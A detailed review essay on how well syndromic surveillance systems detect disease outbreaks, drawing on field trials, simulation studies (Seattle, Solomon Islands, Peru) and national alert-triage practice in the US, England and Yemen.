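*Evaluating real-time syndromic surveillance signals from ambulatory care data in four states* (2010) reported the final results, including the 62 alerts the system sent. Because a cluster can stay inside the 14-day window and cross the threshold again the next day, the researchers combined related alerts into 17 groups, each of which the health departments could investigate as one possible outbreak. The median group had eight cases in seven zip codes over seven days, but the largest had 106.

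| Finding | Alert groups |
|---|---|
| True cluster of chickenpox | 2 |
| Plausible cluster, unconfirmed | 6 |
| Spurious | 6 |
| Not investigated | 3 |

Over the same period, ordinary surveillance found 124 clusters of illness in the four areas, each affecting 2 to 75 people, and none was related to an alert.

The two chickenpox clusters were therefore apparently missing from the health departments' own lists, so the system did find something new, but not something the departments needed to know. In the interim results, the most statistically unusual cluster of the first eight months had also been medically minor. It had a recurrence interval of 3,333 days and consisted of 38 patients with skin lesions in Massachusetts, compared with an expected 15, who turned out to have uncomplicated tick bites.

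The outbreaks that triggered no alert were more serious. In Minnesota alone, the health department recorded 36 clusters of stomach illness outside institutions in those eight months. They included several norovirus outbreaks with dozens of people ill and an outbreak at a pig roast that sickened 26 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure.

### A light workload is a different finding from a useful system

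The 2010 paper concludes that the number of false alarms was reasonable, and the figures support this. Health departments spent a median of 50 minutes on each alert group, and never more than eight hours. Even if all 17 had taken eight hours, the total would have been 136 hours, or 34 per area. (This leaves out the cost of building and running the system.)

But the researchers had largely determined the workload in advance by choosing the threshold. With a recurrence interval of 365 days, each syndrome in each area should produce about one alert a year by chance. For ten syndromes in four areas, that is about 40 a year, or somewhat fewer after the three-case rule removes the smallest clusters. The 62 alerts were more than that, but not vastly more. They identified none of the 124 known clusters, so a threshold too high to produce any alerts would have found just as many and created no work.

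The earlier Minnesota data give little reason to think that lowering the threshold would have helped, even if the departments had time to investigate more alerts. When Yih and colleagues lowered the threshold there from a two-year recurrence interval to a two-week one, the number of outbreaks with a matching alert rose from one to 14, but this was no more than would be expected by chance. Health departments would have had many more alerts to investigate, with no evidence that they would detect more outbreaks.

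The paper also concludes that no true cluster the system detected was of public health interest. This is well supported for the two chickenpox clusters but less so for the rest. Six other groups were plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody investigated another three. The positive predictive value is 2 out of 17 (12%) if only confirmed clusters count, and 8 out of 17 (47%) if plausible ones do too. The departments would probably have learned of a serious outbreak among the nine uncertain groups in some other way, but a mild one could easily have gone unnoticed.

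### Was the coverage too small?

The researchers suggest that the system may have missed the known clusters because it covered too few people and many of the clusters were small. This is very plausible for the small clusters, since the median cluster had only six people ill. If 8% of the population belongs to the health plan, a cluster of six would include half a member on average, and the chance that it includes at least three, as the alert rule required, is below 1%. For the 26 people at the pig roast, the chance is about one in three, even if all of them saw a doctor. These figures assume that patients' memberships are independent, which is not quite right for families and coworkers, and the 8% applies to only one of the four areas.

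Full coverage would have captured about twelve times as many patients from each outbreak. It would also have captured about twelve times as many ordinary visits, but chance variation in a count grows only with its square root, so an outbreak would have stood out about three and a half times as clearly.

Wider coverage would still have missed people who stay at home. About two thirds of foodborne outbreaks in Minnesota come from caliciviruses, the family that includes norovirus, and most people who catch one never see a doctor. New York's system covered far more of its city and still raised no alert for any of the 49 stomach outbreaks there. The scan also sorts patients by home zip code, so it separates people who fell ill after lunch at the same downtown restaurant. Low coverage is probably enough to explain why the four-state system missed most of the small clusters, but I doubt wider coverage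 alone would have made it good at finding stomach outbreaks.

### The Ontario trial

A system can also fail because nobody knows what to do with an alert. Ontario's local health agencies each decided for themselves whether and how to use syndromic surveillance. *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic* describes 26 systems running there during the 2009 flu pandemic. Seventeen used a threshold or algorithm, and only eight had a protocol for responding.

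Rivera, Li and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* (2017), tested whether a standard algorithm and protocol would help agencies respond. Fifteen of Ontario's 36 agencies took part, all regular users of emergency department data. The researchers ranked the agencies by population, gave them alternating codes and flipped a coin to decide which code got the algorithm and protocol. After one exclusion and one late arrival, nine agencies had the tools and six continued their usual practice. The trial ran from October 2013 to February 2015, longer than planned, because an ice storm had disrupted the data at the peak of the first flu season.

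The algorithm started from a baseline adjusted for season and day of the week, then kept a running total of the gaps between the observed and expected counts:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - k)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the gap on day $t$, and $k$, set at 1.12, is an allowance that pulls the total back toward zero on ordinary days. An alert required a total above 2 on two consecutive days. Suppose gaps are measured in standard deviations, and visits run two standard deviations above the baseline every day. The total then grows by 0.88 a day, passes 2 on the third day and triggers an alert on the fourth. This method, called CUSUM, can detect a modest, sustained rise even if no single day looks alarming. Agency staff had chosen a version with few false alerts, about one every 150 days in simulations, over more sensitive ones.

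The protocol required staff to look first for an innocent explanation, such as duplicated data, then check whether the patients clustered by person, place or time, and finally judge whether the alert mattered for public health.

The agencies recorded 1,969 alerts in their logbooks, and none led them to an outbreak. Two agencies found the alerts reassuring as a sign that flu season had begun, but they based their decision on school absences and laboratory tests.

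| | New tools | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 942 | 1,027 |
| Checked for data problems | 24% | 8% |
| Checked for clustering | 70% | 85% |
| Any action, first year | 18% | 82% |
| Any action, second year | 58% | 38% |
| Watchful waiting, first year | 4% | 66% |
| Watchful waiting, second year | 46% | 20% |

Most of the difference in action comes from "watchful waiting," which meant looking at the data again the next day. It made up about two thirds of all recorded actions. Excluding it, the groups did not differ significantly in either year. Rivera and colleagues could not explain why the pattern reversed in the second year, and staff said in interviews that their practice had not changed.

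Rivera and colleagues suggest that agencies with the new tools may have responded less often because they had become more discriminating. That is possible, but an agency that ignored alerts indiscriminately would have the same low response rate. Distinguishing the two would require alerts that deserved a response, and the trial detected no outbreaks that could provide examples.

The trial was also a weak test of the algorithm. The algorithm took an average of seven days to respond to a simulated rise, and its alerts then reached the agencies about a week late. Agencies with the new tools also kept their old alerts, and only 212 of the 1,969 alerts (11%) came from the standard algorithm. The trial was a fairer test of the protocol, but staff used its check for data problems on only a quarter of alerts.

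The randomized trial included only fifteen agencies, so its estimates were imprecise. In the first year, the odds of any action other than waiting were 0.43 times as high in the group with the new tools as in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 2.92), so the tools could have greatly reduced those odds or nearly tripled them. The logbooks were also unreliable. Staff may have copied and pasted entries, and they described a response for 38% of the alerts they had marked as needing none. Unlike the four-state team, the researchers did not compare the alerts with a list of outbreaks found by other means, so the absence of detected outbreaks cannot be used to estimate sensitivity.

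### Better results from schools

Two other field studies did find outbreaks, and both used school data. *The Impact of Standardized Decision Support on Syndromic Surveillance in Alberta* (2016) describes a similar set of tools applied to school absences in one of two health zones. The zone with the tools received 246 alerts and detected 19 outbreaks, or one for every 13 alerts. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* reports that a system in rural China, which combined reports from clinics, pharmacies and primary schools, produced 40 alerts in 15 months. Five of the alerts proved to be outbreaks (two of chickenpox, two of influenza and one of mumps).

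School absences are better than doctors' visits for detecting outbreaks because they include sick children whose parents don't call a doctor, and because they group together children who infect each other. The Chinese result rests on very little evidence, though. Four of the five confirmed outbreaks came from the reports of a single primary school in Hubei Province, while in Jiangxi Province 36 alerts led to one confirmed outbreak.

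## Simulated outbreaks added to real data in Seattle

Field trials give only a rough idea of sensitivity, because nobody has a complete list of the outbreaks that took place. Researchers can get around this by adding simulated cases to real daily counts on certain days and running a detection method on the total. They then know when the simulated outbreak began and how large it was, and the data still include the real effects of weekends, holidays and flu seasons.

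Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, did this for the health department of Seattle and King County. They took records from nine emergency departments and sorted the chief complaints with a modified version of New York's software. The four series they chose differ greatly in size:

| Series | Mean per day | Standard deviation |
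|---|---|---|
| Respiratory illness | 60 | 16.0 |
| Influenza-like illness | 35 | 9.9 |
| Asthma | 10 | 4.0 |
| Pneumonia hospitalizations | 2 | 1.6 |

The years 2001 to 2003 supplied the history, and the invented outbreaks began on dates in 2004.

### Six ways to judge a day's count

Like the seasonal curve, most detectors compare a count with an expected count $\mu_t$ plus some multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma_t$. They differ in how they estimate $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ (*Detecting outbreaks using a spatial latent field*, 2025).

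Three of the six methods tested in Seattle, called C1, C2 and C3, belong to the CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). They suit places with little past data, because they need less than two weeks of it. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, give the standard formulas:

$$C_1(t) = \frac{Y(t)-\mu_1(t)}{\sigma_1(t)} \qquad C_2(t) = \frac{Y(t)-\mu_2(t)}{\sigma_2(t)} \qquad C_3(t) = \sum_{i=t-2}^{t} \max\left(0,\; C_2(i)-1\right)$$

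C1 uses the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days. C2 uses those of the seven days before the last two, so that the first days of an outbreak do not raise the baseline. C3 subtracts 1 from each of three daily C2 values and adds the results. The usual alert thresholds are 3 for C1 and C2, and 2 for C3.

Here is an invented series in which visits have begun to rise:

| Days ago | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Today |
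|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 30 | 38 | 33 | 41 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 44 | 47 | 50 |

The C2 baseline covers the first seven columns, which have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4.58. C2 is therefore (50 − 35) / 4.58 = 3.27, which triggers an alert. The C1 baseline includes the 44 and the 47, which raise the mean to 38.3 and the standard deviation to 6.34. C1 is therefore 1.85, well short of an alert. If the days before the table followed the same weekly pattern, C2 was 1.96 two days ago and 2.62 yesterday. C3 is then 0.96 + 1.62 + 2.27 = 4.85 today, and it was already above its threshold yesterday, at 2.58.

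Jackson and colleagues used a slightly different version, which subtracts a constant from C1 and C2 and sets negative results to zero. They also chose their own thresholds.

The exponentially weighted moving average smooths the counts before testing them:

$$Y_t = \omega X_t + (1-\omega)Y_{t-1} \qquad T_t = \frac{Y_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\omega/(2-\omega)}}$$

$X_t$ is the day's count and $Y_t$ the smoothed count. With $\omega$ = 0.4, today's count has a weight of 40%, yesterday's 24% and the day before's about 14%. With $\omega$ = 0.9, the smoothed count is almost the same as today's count. A smoothed series varies less, so the square root reduces the standard deviation, by half when $\omega$ = 0.4. Jackson and colleagues tested both values of $\omega$, with a 28-day baseline that ended three days before the day being checked.

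The sixth method is a Poisson regression fitted to three years of data. It is a relative of the Serfling baseline, but has a separate coefficient for each month in place of a smooth wave:

$$E(X_t) = \beta_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{6}\beta_d D_{d,t} + \sum_{m=1}^{11}\beta_{6+m} M_{m,t} + \beta_{18}H_t + \beta_{19}\,t$$

$D$ marks the day of the week, $M$ the month and $H$ a holiday, and the last term is a linear trend. Saturday and December have no coefficients of their own because $\beta_0$ covers them. The method then calculates the probability of seeing at least the observed number of visits if this expectation is right, and raises an alert if that probability is very small.

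### Building the outbreaks and setting the alert rate

Jackson and colleagues based the shapes of their simulated outbreaks on five real epidemics: the 1979 anthrax release in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, a stomach virus that infected people from a single source, Ebola in Uganda, measles in the Netherlands, and a measles outbreak among American students that had several peaks. They scaled each shape to six durations, from 2 to 32 days, and ten sizes, from 5 to 50 cases, which gave 300 outbreaks. Ten one-day outbreaks, for which shape makes no difference, brought the total to 310. They added each outbreak to each of the four series with every other day of 2004 as a start date, which produced 310 × 183 × 4 = 226,920 datasets.

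They ran each method on the series without added cases and looked for the threshold that produced one alert every hundred days on average, an alert rate of 0.01. They did not call this a false-positive rate, because that would have assumed that the real data contained no outbreaks. Flu comes to Seattle every year, and other outbreaks had probably gone unnoticed, so some of the alerts could have been correct.

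Fixing the alert rate also makes the comparison fair, because a method with a looser threshold, like C3 in the example above, can otherwise look better than it is. In the Seattle test, every method produced 3.65 alerts a year per series. Most earlier comparisons had allowed one alert every 20 to 30 days, and Jackson and colleagues thought alerts that frequent would make staff less likely to follow up on any of them.

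Under this rule, the real flu season makes simulated outbreaks at other times of year harder to detect. If most of the year's few alerts fall on flu days, the threshold has to be high enough to exclude all but the most extreme of those days, and a simulated outbreak in July has to cross the same threshold.

### Half the outbreaks at best

| Method | Share of outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| C1 | 34% |
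| C3 | 36% |
| C2 | 39% |
| Moving average, ω = 0.4 | 41% |
| Moving average, ω = 0.9 | 45% |
| Poisson regression | 54% |

The regression did best in every series and at every outbreak size. Jackson and colleagues suggest this was because it was the only method that corrected for the day of the week. They had expected different methods to suit different outbreaks. With the alert rate held equal, C3 did slightly worse than C2, although C3 is supposed to be good at detecting outbreaks that build slowly.

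The average results depend heavily on which outbreaks the researchers chose to simulate, so results for specific scenarios are more informative. The regression detected 85% of outbreaks when visits averaged 2 a day and 28% when they averaged 60. Five extra cases are about three standard deviations in the pneumonia series but a third of a standard deviation in the respiratory series.

In the series for influenza-like illness, which averaged 35 visits a day, the regression detected a one-day surge of 20 cases only 46% of the time. It detected a one-day surge of 35 cases, which doubled the usual number, 84% of the time. When the same 35 cases were spread over two days, it detected them 55% to 74% of the time, depending on how they were divided. Jackson and colleagues point out that an alert physician, or anyone looking at a graph of the counts, would probably also notice a doubling within a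 day or two.

Some of the detections were luck, because the real data would have triggered an alert during the outbreak anyway. This is more likely the longer an outbreak lasts. If alerts fell on random days at a rate of 0.01 per day, at least one would fall within 1 − 0.99³² = 28% of 32-day outbreaks, and within about 10% of all 310 outbreaks. Real alerts tend to cluster, which would lower these figures somewhat. But in the respiratory series the worst of the six methods detected only 11% of outbreaks, so it may have been hardly better than picking days at random. Jackson and colleagues noticed the same effect when the regression appeared to detect some very long outbreaks more often than shorter ones.

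### Why slow growth is hardest to see

The shape of an outbreak affected detection less than its size and duration did. Only C1 detected some shapes significantly more often than others, and it did best when people caught the illness from a single source. But outbreaks with most of their cases at the start tended to raise an alert sooner than those that built up slowly.

Slow growth is hard for the C methods to detect because their baseline rises with the outbreak. Suppose the daily count in the earlier example rises by one visit each day. The C2 baseline is centered six days back, so today's count is only about six visits above it, however long the growth has lasted, and C2 stays at about 1.2. After a month the hospitals see 65 patients a day instead of 35, and there has probably been no alert. The C1 baseline is centered four days back, so the gap is only four visits.

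A three-year regression does not have this problem, because its forecast stays at about 35 visits. But it can miss a long outbreak because it tests each day separately, so small daily excesses do not accumulate. Fifty cases over 32 days add about 1.6 a day, which is only 0.16 standard deviations in the series for influenza-like illness, where the standard deviation is 9.9. The running total from the Ontario trial would not help either, because its daily allowance of 1.12 standard deviations is far larger than this excess.

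The longest outbreaks in the Seattle simulation were hard to detect partly because the simulation limited each outbreak to 50 cases, which left longer outbreaks with fewer cases per day. A real epidemic that keeps growing will eventually cross the regression's threshold, but the simulation suggests that a health department would miss the early weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

A long baseline that includes past epidemics can hide new ones, as Stoto warned. *EpiGIS pro* (2026), which describes a disease-monitoring platform, tested a seasonal baseline on Australian flu data from 2022 to 2024. With a threshold of two standard deviations, this method flagged only 3.6% of the weeks in known flu peaks. Many of the peak weeks were within the normal range for the time of year.

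### Worse results in the Solomon Islands, perfect ones in Peru

Simulations elsewhere have also found low sensitivity. Craig, Joshua and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, evaluated the national system of the Solomon Islands, where ten hospitals and clinics report weekly totals for a few syndromes. They first trimmed extreme values from the real data, to take out outbreaks that nobody had recorded. Then they added 16 patterns of extra cases, which lasted between one and four weeks. These are the median results:

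| Extra cases, relative to the expected number | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 21.3% |
| 150% | 27.5% |
| 200% | 40.5% |

The median false alert rate was 10.8%, which in weekly data would mean five or six false alerts a year for each series. An outbreak that added 50% was therefore about as likely to raise an alert as an ordinary week. Craig and colleagues call the algorithm "moderately sensitive." That seems generous, but they also advise the country not to rely on it alone.

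In the Solomon Islands, detection was worst where the usual count was small, the reverse of the Seattle result. The two studies set the size of their added outbreaks differently. Jackson and colleagues added a fixed number of cases, while Craig and colleagues added a percentage of the count, and 50% of a very small count may be a single patient. Chance variation in a count grows roughly with its square root, so as the count grows, a fixed number of extra cases becomes harder to detect and a fixed percentage becomes easier. Which result applies depends on whether an outbreak would affect a certain number of people or a certain share of them.

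Alsentzer, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System*, report what looks like a far better result. They applied three methods to weekly diarrhea counts at Peruvian navy sites and compared the alerts with six confirmed outbreaks at five of the sites between 2009 and 2011. Each method detected all six outbreaks. A simple control chart and an exponentially weighted moving average each raised 13 alerts, for a positive predictive value of 46%. A modified C3 raised 20 alerts, for a positive predictive value of 30%, although the paper's abstract gives the lowest value as 27%.

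These outbreaks were much easier to detect. In one, 12 of about 48 people on a ship fell ill. The ship had reported 114 cases in five years, or fewer than one every two weeks. At a larger clinic in Ancón, the two outbreaks had 33 and 22 cases, against an average of about 8 a week. Even the least conspicuous outbreak, with 22 cases, was nearly three times the weekly average, comparable to the largest category in the Solomon Islands, and its cases were not spread over a month.

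The perfect sensitivity also partly reflects the study's design. Alsentzer and colleagues defined a true outbreak as one that the surveillance system had identified and field staff had then confirmed, so an outbreak the system missed could not lower the measured sensitivity. They also tuned the methods on data from Ancón, choosing settings that detected every outbreak there, and then included Ancón's two outbreaks in the test. Only the other four outbreaks were at sites not used for tuning. Even if all six are counted, detecting every one is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

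The predictive value is more impressive, but it partly reflects how common outbreaks were. Six outbreaks in about 15 site-years is one every two and a half years at each site. The control chart raised only seven false alerts, so nearly half its alerts were real. With the same number of false alerts but one outbreak every ten years at each site, about 18% would be real. Simulations cannot provide this kind of predictive value, because the researchers choose how many outbreaks there are.

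### Newer detectors

Recent comparisons show that newer methods can detect large waves of disease sooner, but provide little evidence that small outbreaks have become easier to find at a low alert rate.

Noufaily and colleagues had already confirmed part of the Seattle result in 2019, using simulated versions of English data. Regression methods again flagged more of the outbreak days than C1, C2 and C3, and this time they also raised fewer false alerts. With their standard thresholds, C2 and C3 raised alerts on 17% and 19% of days without an outbreak. The researchers ran them on seven-day totals, which overlap from one day to the next and may have increased these rates. All the methods missed the smallest outbreaks most often. Adjusting the C methods may not help much. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (2025), a study from Brazil, found that changing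 the settings and baseline lengths barely affected the performance of C1 and C2.

A machine-learning method appears to do much better in Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025), *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*. The researchers, from Germany's Robert Koch Institute, trained a rotation forest, which combines many decision trees, on German COVID-19 counts and compared it with C1. These are the results for individual counties:

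| | Rotation forest | C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak days flagged | 58% | 16% |
| Ordinary days flagged | 20% | 2% |
| Outbreaks detected at any time | 73% | 69% |
| Outbreaks detected within five days | 63% | 64% |

The forest flagged ordinary days ten times as often as C1, yet detected no more outbreaks within the first five days. At the national level it detected 89% of outbreaks within five days, against 56% for C1, but it again flagged more ordinary days, 20% against 1%. A lower threshold for C1 would have narrowed the gap by an unknown amount. There was also no independent list of outbreaks. A majority vote of three other algorithms determined which days belonged to an outbreak, and the forest, unlike C1, had been trained on labels made in the same way.

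Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A smoothing and bootstrap-based framework for early outbreak detection*, made a fairer comparison with COVID-19 data from Singapore by choosing settings that kept false positives below a fixed limit. Their method estimates the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes, by dividing the cases of the last three days by those of the three days before. Daily counts of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 give an estimate of 150 / 60 = 2.5. The method first smooths out the effects of weekends and holidays, then checks whether the ratio is higher than chance would explain. It detected outbreaks sooner than the C methods. But these were national waves of new variants that grew clearly before peaking. A slow rise would give a ratio barely above 1, which is hard to tell from chance.

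The most promising newer result comes from software that reads doctors' notes. Homburg, Danoe and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, used a language model to find unusual notes by Dutch general practitioners and group similar ones. They added 30 invented consultations with symptoms of West Nile virus to the records for February 2020. The system flagged 29 of them and put 27 into a single cluster of 33. Thirty extra visits would be easy to miss in a count of all patients with fever, but notes that mention mosquitoes stand out because few Dutch patients mention them in February.

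This was one invented cluster of a distinctive illness, so it gives no general estimate of sensitivity. The system found no clusters in July 2022, a month without known outbreaks. It found 32 clusters in the real data for January and February 2020, before the first confirmed Dutch case of COVID-19. One consisted of eight patients with complaints such as a cough, a headache and a metallic taste. The researchers now think these may have been early cases of COVID-19, but at the time someone would have had to pick this cluster out from the other 31.

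## National systems with more alerts than staff can review

The Dutch researchers had 32 clusters to review. The US national system generates about 35,000 alerts a week, so its users have to ignore most of them. How they choose which alerts to read matters at least as much as the detection method.

### BioSense changes its aim

CDC started BioSense in November 2003 to detect disease outbreaks early, whether natural or caused by terrorists. According to *Biosurveillance*, a review of such systems, BioSense collected diagnosis codes from veterans' and military clinics, drug sales from pharmacies, and test orders from a large laboratory company. CDC analysts examined the data first, and public health officials could then read summary reports.

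An analyst at a national system can see an alert but has difficulty checking it. New York's staff could phone the emergency department behind an alert, but a CDC analyst would normally need help from the local health department, which often had a system of its own. *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* cites a survey from 2007 and 2008 in which 83% of the responding state, territorial and large-city departments had their own systems. By then the aims of BioSense also included "situational awareness," which mostly means following an event that people already know about. A later revision was to replace CDC's national datasets with state and local ones.

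Health departments now share the BioSense Platform and analyze its data with software from Johns Hopkins University. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, an overview of this software, gives principles that came from its users. An alert should direct a small staff toward data worth a closer look, and it cannot establish an outbreak without other evidence. Successful users value the methods more for tracking known or suspected outbreaks, checking rumors and following the effects of severe weather.

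By September 2023, CDC's platform covered 78% of the country's emergency departments, and the agency wanted to reach 80% of non-federal ones by the end of 2024. Oregon uses the data to look for pesticide poisonings, New Mexico uses it to study illness among homeless people, and Illinois gets an automatic message when a traveler from a region with Ebola seeks care. *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings* used the platform to count poisonings by fentanyl and similar drugs.

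In each of these uses, somebody already knows what to look for and searches the records for it, rather than waiting for a count to rise above its seasonal baseline. This makes the base-rate problem much smaller. A single traveler from an Ebola region is worth a phone call even when the total number of fever patients is normal.

### An alert list that nobody reads

*What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (2019) reports that the national version of ESSENCE generates 35,000 alerts a week. A local version can add as many as 5,000 alerts a week. Some states have a good process for passing alerts on to local health departments, but many lack the staff, and practitioners frequently ignore the alerts altogether.

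Stoto had imagined about thirty false alarms a day for the whole country, with ten data series in each county. ESSENCE produces about 5,000 alerts a day, partly because its national list divides the data by syndrome, county and age group. With 3,000 counties, ten syndromes and five age groups, there would be 150,000 series. At the alert rate of 0.01 that Jackson and colleagues used in Seattle, these would produce 1,500 alerts a day even with no outbreaks. Many of the series would also have such small counts that two or three patients could trigger an alert.

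Spending one minute on each alert would take 583 hours a week, the full working time of nearly 15 people. One minute is enough to look at a graph, but investigations take longer, with a median of 50 minutes per alert group in the four-state trial.

It is therefore sensible for any one practitioner to ignore the list, but doing so lowers the sensitivity of the whole system. Suppose the software detects half of all outbreaks, raising one alert for each, and staff read a random tenth of all alerts. They will learn of only 5% of outbreaks this way, although a simulation would still show a sensitivity of 50%. This loss is the practical effect of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because so many earlier ones needed no action.

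### Reading the top 5%

Staff can choose which alerts to review better than at random if they rank them first. Virginia's health department tested ranking rules in 2008, and the results influenced "myAlerts," an ESSENCE function that lets users set their own conditions for an alert. The 2019 study ranked the alerts on the national list and compared the top 5% with the rest by number of cases, excess over the expected number, and how long the increase lasted. The two groups differed, and the researchers hoped to turn the differences into cutoff values that practitioners could use.

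These differences do not show that the top 5% contained more outbreaks. If the ranking rules favor large and persistent increases, the top alerts will have those traits whatever caused them. A proper test would establish what caused a sample of alerts from both groups, including some from far down the list. The researchers had preliminary feedback that the method might pick out clusters of public health importance, and tests of the cutoffs were under way at sites with more detailed data.

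Even a ranking that works well would leave the country's health departments to share 1,750 alerts a week (5% of 35,000). It would also tend to put the wrong outbreaks at the bottom, because three patients with an unusual rash are only a small excess and an attack on its first day has not had time to persist. The zip code cluster around the New York school, with six excess cases, would probably have ranked low too.

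### England scores each alert

England's national team calls each threshold crossing an "alarm" and puts it through a scored risk assessment before telling anyone else. It keeps the word "alert" for the few alarms that it passes on. The process dates from the London Olympics, when the organizers needed a daily report and a long list of unexplained statistical results would not have helped them much.

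The Health Protection Agency's *Syndromic Surveillance Report London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2013) describes how the team tested nearly 4,000 data series every day. Roughly 3,700 of these came from family doctors and covered 23 syndromes in about 161 local areas. The threshold for the family doctor series was the upper 99% limit, so chance alone would put about 37 of them above it on a typical day.

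The team filtered the local alerts with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which takes into account how many tests were run. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and then keeps the $k$ alerts with the smallest p-values. Here $q$ is the share of false positives that the analyst is willing to accept among the alerts kept. With $m$ = 3,700 and $q$ set at 0.05 for illustration, a single alert on its own would need a p-value below about 0.000014. If 40 areas had unusually low p-values on the same day, each would need only 0.00054. The filter is therefore much kinder to an event that affects many places at once than to one confined to a single town. Regional and national alerts skipped this filter and went straight to assessment.

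A scientist then scored each remaining alert. If it still seemed important, a consultant epidemiologist assessed it as well. The daily report marked an increase amber if it was statistically significant and red only if the team also thought it might affect public health. This let readers see the statistical result and the team's judgment separately.

The team had eight full-time equivalent staff before the Games and added two temporary information officers and extra consultant time during them. Two groups alternated, four days on and four days off, and produced 73 daily reports, 94% of which arrived by the 3 p.m. deadline. *Syndromic surveillance and its utilisation for mass gatherings* describes most of the alarms as ordinary summer problems, such as heat illness and stomach upsets. Emergency visits for drunkenness rose around the opening ceremony.

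### From 67,505 alerts to 62

The process became routine after the Games. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the team's records from August 2013 to October 2015. By then the software was testing more than 12,000 series a day and producing about 100 alerts, a rate of around 0.8%.

In the first stage, an analyst scores each alert from 0 to 3 on four questions: how large the excess is, whether the alert is a repeat, whether several data systems show it, and whether it goes against the national trend. A high total usually leads to the second stage, where the consultant considers the season, geography, age groups and severity. The analyst can also use unscored information, such as a conversation with a field epidemiologist, when deciding whether to involve the consultant.

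| Stage | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the record | 67,505 | 100% |
| Second-stage scores recorded | 573 | 0.85% |
| Decision to monitor | 380 | 0.56% |
| Decision to notify public health colleagues | 62 | 0.09% |

Analysts added about 0.1% of the entries by hand after noticing increases that had not crossed a threshold. The team passed on roughly the same number of entries, though Lake and colleagues do not report how many of those 62 had been added by hand.

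Colleagues elsewhere in the health service therefore received two or three notifications a month instead of about 100 alerts a day. This explains how a national team of about ten people can keep up, but the team still had to look at nearly every alert. England could do this because its list was about a fiftieth the length of the American one. The same procedure would not solve the ESSENCE problem unless somebody also raised the thresholds or tested fewer series.

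The 62 were alerts that an epidemiologist thought important, and nobody established independently whether they were outbreaks, so 0.09% is not the system's positive predictive value. An outbreak that staff wrongly dismissed would appear in the record as a correct decision to do nothing. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that different analysts may have judged similar cases differently.

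The first-stage score does not separate important alerts from unimportant ones very well. Alerts that led to a notification averaged 6.81 points out of 12, and those that led to no action averaged 5.04. Because about a thousand alerts needed no action for every one that did, this small gap leaves many unimportant alerts with high scores. Analysts and consultants evidently do much of the useful sorting using their own knowledge.

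### Could software do the sorting?

Lake and colleagues tried to predict the team's decisions from 25 recorded attributes of each alert. Their simplest method, naive Bayes, treats the attributes as independent once the decision is known:

$$P(C \mid A_1,\dots,A_N) \propto P(C)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(A_i \mid C)$$

$C$ is one of the three possible decisions and $A_1$ to $A_N$ are the attributes. The software learns from past records how often each attribute occurs with each decision. It then multiplies these frequencies together for each decision and picks the one with the highest result.

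The software was right 99.1% of the time, but choosing "no action" for every alert would have been right 99.3% of the time. Of the 62 alerts for which the team chose notification, the software recommended notification for 32, monitoring for 22 and no action for 8. It recommended monitoring or notification for 864 alerts, including 365 of the 442 for which the team had chosen one or the other. A stricter method recommended only 13 notifications, of which 11 were correct, but it missed the team's other 51.

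The software could not reduce 67,505 alerts to 864 on its own, because its inputs included the analysts' scores and whether the analyst had called in a consultant. The consultant input was the most informative of the 25. The software was largely working out the final decision from earlier human decisions, so the study did not measure how well it would sort alerts that no one had reviewed. Lake and colleagues recommend using it to support staff, especially new analysts, and note that an unfamiliar threat may have no precedent in the records.

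### Yemen's 95% and its five outbreaks

Yemen's electronic early warning system seems to have the opposite problem from England's, since staff there judged most alerts to be true. Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*, give these figures for three of the five years they studied:

| | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
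| Alerts | 2,075 | 5,321 | 126,555 |
| Alerts that staff verified | 1,561 | 5,046 | 120,637 |
| Share verified | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Outbreaks | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Dureab and colleagues use "positive predictive value" to mean the share of alerts that were verified. But verification mainly meant checking that the patients fitted the definition of the disease and that there were enough of them to cross the threshold. Staff could not arrange laboratory tests or field investigations for every alert during a war. A verified alert therefore shows that a clinic probably did see the cases it reported, which is useful but much weaker than showing that there was an outbreak.

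Dividing outbreaks by alerts gives a far lower figure, 0.3% for 2013 and 0.004% for 2017. This understates the share of alerts that were part of an outbreak, because one outbreak can set off alerts at many clinics for weeks. If each of the six outbreaks in 2013 had caused 50 alerts, then 300 of the 2,075 alerts, or 14%, would have been part of an outbreak. The true share can't be calculated from the published totals, which don't include the number of alerts per outbreak. The four-state researchers avoided this problem by grouping related alerts before counting.

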